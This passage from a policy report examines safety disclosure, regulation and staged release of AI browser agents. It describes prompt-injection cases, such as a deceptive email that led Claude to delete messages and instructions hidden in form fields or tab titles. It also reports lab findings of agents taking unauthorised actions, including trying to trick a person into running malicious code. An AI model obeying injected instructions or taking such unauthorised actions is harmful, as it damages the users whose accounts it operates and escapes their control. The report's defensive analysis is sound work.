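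Vendors also have wide freedom over what they publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluations, safety evaluations, third-party tests, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. Across five browser agents, 24 of the 40 fields had no public information.

| Kind of agent | Safety fields with no public information | Share in the paper | Share in Cambridge's press release |
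|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 24 of 40 | 60% | 64% |
| Enterprise | 69 of 104 | 66% | 63% |
| Chat | 42 of 96 | 44% | 43% |

The percentages in the last column come from the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, which ranked browser agents worst. Its figures probably come from an earlier count, since it reports 198 empty fields across the whole index and the paper reports 227. In the paper's figures, enterprise agents do worse than browser agents, which are still well behind chat agents.

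None of the five browser agents had a system card of its own. OpenAI's launch post for Atlas referred readers to the card for ChatGPT agent, a related product that runs on OpenAI's servers. The researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet's agent, no third-party testing and no documented sandbox.

Comet's entry in the AI Agent Index lists no AI safety framework, but it does list compliance with the EU's GDPR, with SOC 2 (a security standard that business customers often ask for) and with PCI (which protects card payments). Perplexity had documented what governments, customers and card companies require. Across the index, 25 of the 30 agents had no disclosed internal safety results, but only five had no compliance standard on record.

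Law can't be the whole explanation, because companies under the same rules disclose very different amounts. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while Manus, another general-purpose agent, had it in one. Disclosure can also differ between documents from the same company. Manic (2026), in *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*, reports that Meta disclosed in an engineering post, but not in its other document, that its Muse agent browses the web as the user's own activity.

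The index is limited evidence about today's products. It describes them as of 31 December 2025, before Google released auto browse. The researchers read documents and did not test the agents, so a field may be empty even though the vendor has a good safeguard that it never described. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

### What governments require and what they only advise

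Most official work on agent security is still advice. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to secure AI agents, including against hijacking through hostile data. In February it published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. Both were consultations, and companies don't have to follow NIST's guidance unless a contract or another rule requires it.

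The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection might never have a complete fix, and advised designers to limit the damage a misled model can do. That advice supports the approach of sandboxes such as CELLMATE, but it is only guidance.

Another British body, the AI Security Institute, tests agents directly. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the institute found agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions, including one attempt that involved tricking a person into running malicious code. These tests show that a government can examine agents from competing vendors, but they weren't specific to browsers, and finding a problem in a laboratory doesn't create a rule that products must meet.

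The EU has binding laws, but the parts that matter most here do not apply yet. The AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems is still about a year away at the earliest. The Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant because it covers software products generally and names browsers among those that need closer scrutiny. Under its timetable, the duties fall on manufacturers in two stages:

- From 11 September 2026, they must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The reports go to authorities.
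- From 11 December 2027, they must test their products' security regularly. Where the risks call for it, the product must also record relevant internal activity, such as access to data.

The first stage is in force, but it is unclear whether a successful prompt injection counts as exploiting a vulnerability. Vendors disagree about this in their own bug programmes, as the mixed replies to Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed. The second stage could become the first general duty to log and test that applies to browser agents. It won't necessarily produce the log a customer needs, because a manufacturer could record that the agent opened a shop's website but not the order it placed. Neither law requires vendors to publish an attack success rate.

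Weak requirements on companies explain the lack of published evidence better than they explain the lack of safeguards. A company can build a good safeguard without being required to, but it has little reason to publish an unflattering test result if its competitors publish nothing.

### The case against a general lag

Anthropic released its extension in stages and published test results from the start. Its researchers ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with Claude set to act without asking the user. Attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. In one successful attack without the safeguards, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them. On a smaller set of attacks specific to browsers, such as instructions hidden in form fields or tab titles, the safeguards reduced the rate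 from 35.7 per cent to zero.

An 11.2 per cent attack success rate is high for software with access to someone's email, but Anthropic disclosed it and limited the pilot to 1,000 users. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited the company with devoting most of its announcement to the risks. Two days earlier, he had written that he expected the idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". When Anthropic later opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan, it cited improved resistance to attacks. The general release came about a year after the pilot began.

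Google expanded auto browse gradually, from computers to phones and from its expensive plans to a cheaper one. At one stage it limited Pro subscribers to 20 requests a day and Ultra subscribers to 200. Subscription prices and daily quotas limit exposure to a risk, but they don't make each task safer. Without a published attack success rate, outsiders can't tell why Google judged the agent ready for more users.

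Browsers also update quickly, which counts in the vendors' favour. Parker says that Chrome's automatic updates let Google deliver fixes to users very fast, and Google's release notes from March 2026 list a planned move to a two-week release cycle. A short delay may do little harm when the vendor recognises the flaw, as with Google's early fix for BragJack. Fast delivery doesn't help when a vendor rejects or ignores a report, or struggles to write a fix, as most of the vendors did with BioShocking.

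There is also a serious argument for waiting, because a control designed before anyone uses the product may be wrong. Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command from a coding agent, even though approval prompts had looked like a sensible safeguard. Anthropic similarly said of its browser pilot that internal testing can't reproduce the full variety of what people do online. A strict limit on websites might push frustrated users to turn the limit off or choose a product with fewer safeguards.

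That argument justifies a small release more than a large one, since a vendor can learn how people use an agent from 1,000 volunteers. It also applies much more to the controls that did lag, which were rules for individual actions on a website and permissions for outside programs. Both are hard to design, and it was reasonable to expect early versions to need changes. Vendors generally shipped the simplest controls with their agents, including confirmations before purchases, a way to stop a task and, in Anthropic's case, permissions for each site, so the claim of a lag is mostly wrong for these.

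The delay is hardest to defend for logs that customers can export, because a vendor that says it must watch real use before it can set the right limits already needs some record of what its agents do. Atlas and Cowork both became available to businesses without exportable logs.
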